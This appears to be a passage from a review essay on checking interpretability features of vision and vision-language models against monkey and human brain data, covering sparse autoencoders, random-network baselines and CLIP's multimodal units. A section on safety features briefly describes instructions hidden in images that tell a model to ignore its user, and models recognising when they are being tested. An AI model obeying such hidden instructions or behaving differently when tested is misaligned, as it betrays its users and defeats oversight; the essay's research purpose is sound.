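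Even the number of words such as "a" and "the" in a description predicted activity in the scene areas, with scores of 0.14 and 0.16. In face and body areas, differences between captions and narratives persisted after Nadolskis and colleagues replaced the meaningful words with unrelated ones. The 14.6 per cent figure might therefore change considerably with other captions or another language model.

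Direct evidence shows that these choices matter. In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues had five open vision-language models describe 906 of the photographs, then fed the descriptions to text-only models. The human-written captions, from the same collection that Conwell and colleagues used, predicted responses in human face, body and place areas less well than any of the machine-written ones. The best machine-written captions predicted these responses nearly as well as image features did. Better captions might therefore also raise the language models' scores in monkeys, which would strengthen the monkey razor.

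Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, favour the more ambitious reading that the senses transform their inputs into a common space similar to that of language models. They asked 63 people to judge the similarity of 100 scenes and, separately, of 100 matching captions. A common space is compatible with the macaque results if it reflects the visible world rather than language, as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis would predict. Even if such a space exists, we would still not know which individual features it contains.

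Monkey data also cannot stand in for human data without further checks. In Conwell and colleagues' data, networks that predicted human cortex well tended to predict macaque IT well (rank correlation 0.53 for vision networks and 0.64 for language models). But *Cross-Species RSA Reveals Conserved Early Visual Alignment but Divergent Higher-Area Rankings* (2026) reports that model rankings differ between the two species in higher areas. Its human and macaque data for those areas come from different sets of pictures, so the disagreement is weaker evidence of a species difference than it would be if both sets were the same.

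### Categories that monkeys don't learn

Some categories in a multimodal model depend on culture, and macaques may be the wrong animal for validating those. Han Zhang, Gouki Okazawa and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences trained three monkeys to sort pictures into two groups and then tested them on new pictures. Wang (2026) explains in *How monkeys carve up the visual world* that the new pictures show which rule a learner is using. A learner who sees a flamingo in one group and a tuna in the other might have learned "bird or fish" or "flies or swims", and how they sort a penguin shows which.

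The monkeys completed about 315,000 trials across more than ten tasks, and learned common categories within two or three days. In pictures they had never seen, including pictures of new types of object, they could distinguish animate from inanimate, indoor from outdoor, and large objects from small ones. When the experimenters assigned pictures to groups at random, the monkeys learned more slowly and generalised poorly. They also failed to generalise the distinction between Eastern and Western cultural objects, which people did well.

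Across all tasks, the monkeys' choices most resembled those of networks trained on images alone, while people's choices were closer to those of networks trained to match images with language. Macaque data can therefore be a reasonable standard for a feature such as "animate" but a poor one for "Western furniture". Wang notes that even when the monkeys succeeded, they may have sorted pictures by visual patterns without understanding what it means to be alive.

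The monkeys' behavioural failure does not prove that IT lacks the relevant information. A weighted sum of IT activity might separate many Eastern objects from Western ones by their colours or ornaments. IT activity would then predict the response of the "Western furniture" unit, but this would not confirm the unit's label. Monkeys with richer experience might also learn the distinction, so the experiment shows a limit of these monkeys, and perhaps not of the macaque brain in general.

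### Multimodal neurons and concept cells

The best-known resemblance between a multimodal model and the brain involves a brain area outside the ventral stream. In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues described what they called multimodal neurons in CLIP's image encoder. One responded to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and a picture of the word "spider". Goh and colleagues compared these units with concept cells, which Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues had reported in 2005 in epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains. One such cell responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name.

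Concept cells lie in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, is important for memory, and receives signals from the ventral stream. They typically respond about 300 milliseconds after a picture appears, about 200 milliseconds later than IT neurons. Many respond to people and places that the patient knows. An image encoder computes a CLIP unit's response in a single pass, without any memory of particular encounters. If CLIP units do resemble concept cells, the encoder combines something like late visual processing with associations that the brain forms elsewhere.

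There is little evidence that CLIP units closely match concept cells. Goh and colleagues knew about concept cells when they looked for similar units, and the comparison rests on a few striking examples rather than on responses to a large common set of images. The brain and CLIP both learned that a name and a face go together, so we should expect similar responses even if they learned it differently. The comparison makes it reasonable to hypothesize that the unit represents Spider-Man, but researchers then have to test that in CLIP.

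### Features that matter for safety

Some of the features that safety researchers most want to find have even less of a counterpart in the brain. Reading text in images is a partial exception. An attacker can hide an instruction in a picture, so it would be useful to know which features represent the text and which lead the model to follow the instruction. People have a region of the ventral stream that responds strongly to written words, so fMRI could help check a feature that represents how words look. In 2020, Rishi Rajalingham, Kohitij Kar and colleagues found that IT activity in monkeys that had never learned to read could help distinguish English words from meaningless strings of letters.

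Neither result can be used to check the feature that makes a model treat the words as a command. A stop sign on a street and a sentence telling the model to ignore its user may both activate features for text, but only the sentence is an attempt to take over the model. No recording from IT could confirm that a network represents this difference, because it depends on what the words mean and who has the right to give instructions.

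The same applies to a feature that is active when a model recognises that it is being tested. A model might infer this from an artificial-looking picture, the wording of a question or something earlier in the conversation. Neural recordings could at most help check the response to the visual cue. If a researcher labelled a unit "test recognition" when it responded only to computer-generated images, a good match with IT would make the wrong label look better supported.

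Sharkey and colleagues give a more general reason not to expect a neural standard for everything a model does. They cite a small transformer that learned to add numbers on a circle, as on a clock, using Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. A person would carry digits instead. Researchers understood the network's method only by examining it after training, and no comparison with a brain would have suggested it.

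### Interpretable features in random networks

Interpretability researchers therefore need ways to test features without neural data, and neuroscientists have already made some of the mistakes to avoid. One was to compare a trained network's score for predicting neural responses with zero, although untrained networks also predict them. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applies the equivalent untrained baseline to sparse autoencoders.

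Researchers trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. For each autoencoder, another language model described 100 dictionary entries, using examples of text that activated each one. It then used each description to judge whether highlighted words in other examples activated the entry. In many settings, entries from trained and random models scored about equally well. A control in which every word received fresh random numbers each time it occurred scored near chance.

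The descriptions of the random models' entries need not be false. A random network still receives different inputs for different words, so an entry may really be active for "cat" and nothing else. The mistake would be to conclude that the network had learned a feature for cats. For this reason, Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each entry's activity was spread over different words, using the entropy

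H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the entry's activity that falls on word i (strictly, on a token, which may be part of a word). An entry active for a single word has an entropy of 0, and one equally active for eight words has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In random models it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way.

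Trained and random networks differed more clearly in the smallest models than in the larger ones. A test that works on a toy model may therefore fail on the models people most want to understand. The experiment covered only language models, but it gives good reason to train an autoencoder on an untrained copy of an image encoder too, before attributing the entries found in the trained encoder to learning.

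### Sparse autoencoders in vision-language models

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* shows how researchers now validate such entries without neural data. It introduces a score for how selectively an entry responds to one kind of thing. The score is the average similarity between pairs of images, as measured by a separate network, DINOv2, with more weight given to pairs in which both images strongly activate the entry. An entry active only for koalas scores high, and one active for both telephones and rulers scores low.

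To check the score against human judgment, the researchers showed people two sets of images and asked which was more focused on a single thing. In 1,000 such questions, the majority of three answers agreed with the score 79 per cent of the time. Agreement was 56 per cent when the two sets' scores differed by less than 0.1 and 94 per cent when they differed by more than 0.8. The score is thus a fair measure of what people see as a coherent set, but it doesn't identify what the entry represents, and it depends on DINOv2 to measure how similar the images are.

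In the CLIP layers studied, the best original unit scored 0.01. The best entry of an autoencoder with no more entries than the layer had units scored between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the layer and the type of autoencoder. This contrast probably exaggerates the improvement. The score first rescales each unit's activity to run from 0 to 1, so a unit that is rarely near its minimum gives substantial weight to almost every image. Its score will be close to the average similarity of random pairs of images, even if the images that activate it most all show koalas. An autoencoder entry avoids this problem because it is zero for most images. A fairer comparison would also set the original units' weaker activity to zero.

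The same work includes an intervention, which is stronger evidence than a similarity score. The researchers inserted an autoencoder between CLIP and the rest of LLaVA, then fixed one entry at a chosen value α for every patch of the image. If the entry's normal strength is f and its direction is **d**, this shifts the activity of a patch by

(α − f)**d**

compared with the unedited reconstruction. Changing a single entry could make LLaVA mention something that was not in the picture or stop mentioning something that was, although nobody had changed the language model or the question.

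Suppressing a feature is more informative than inserting one. If suppressing the parrot feature stops LLaVA from mentioning a parrot that is plainly in the picture, its answer normally depends on something along that direction. Inserting the feature shows only that the language model can respond to the direction when it is unusually strong. In either case, researchers should compare the answer with one based on the unedited reconstruction, because the autoencoder loses some information even without an edit.

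Two versions of ResNet-50 predicted responses at face sites about equally well until parametric control revealed the difference between them. Similarly, a unit's label can fit every image in a collection but fail when researchers change the feature. Researchers can intervene far more easily in a network than in a monkey, so those with access to a model's internals have little reason to stop at correlations.

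### What a method leaves out

Most scores describe what a method captures. In IT, researchers found many of the networks' foreign units only when they turned the regression around and asked what the brain could not predict. Interpretability researchers can look for a similar remainder by replacing a layer's activity with an autoencoder's reconstruction and measuring how much worse the model becomes:

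share of performance lost = (E_rec − E) / (E_zero − E)

Here E is the model's normal prediction error, E_rec is its error with the reconstruction, and E_zero is its error when zeros replace the layer's activity. If the three errors are 2, 2.4 and 10, the reconstruction loses 5 per cent of what the layer contributes. Heap and colleagues point out that the measure is meaningful only for trained models, since a random model performs badly either way.

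A dictionary can miss an important feature and still have a small average loss. If the feature is active in one input out of 10,000, and missing it raises the loss on that input by 5, the average loss rises by only 0.0005. Features for recognising a test or a hidden instruction could easily be this rare in ordinary data, so researchers need to measure the loss separately on inputs where they expect such features to be active.

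### Predictions made in advance

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decisions partly as being able to predict its behaviour from knowledge of its mechanisms, even on arbitrary inputs. By that standard, we can trust a label when it leads to a prediction that could have been wrong. Wang similarly asks whether models of monkey vision could predict, before an experiment, which rules a monkey will fail to learn.

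Goh and colleagues' work on CLIP gives an example that uses no brain data. They had found a unit that responded to both piggy banks and strings of dollar signs. If that description was right and CLIP's classifications depended on the unit, adding dollar signs to any picture should push CLIP towards "piggy bank". They placed dollar signs over a photograph of a poodle, and CLIP classified it as a piggy bank.
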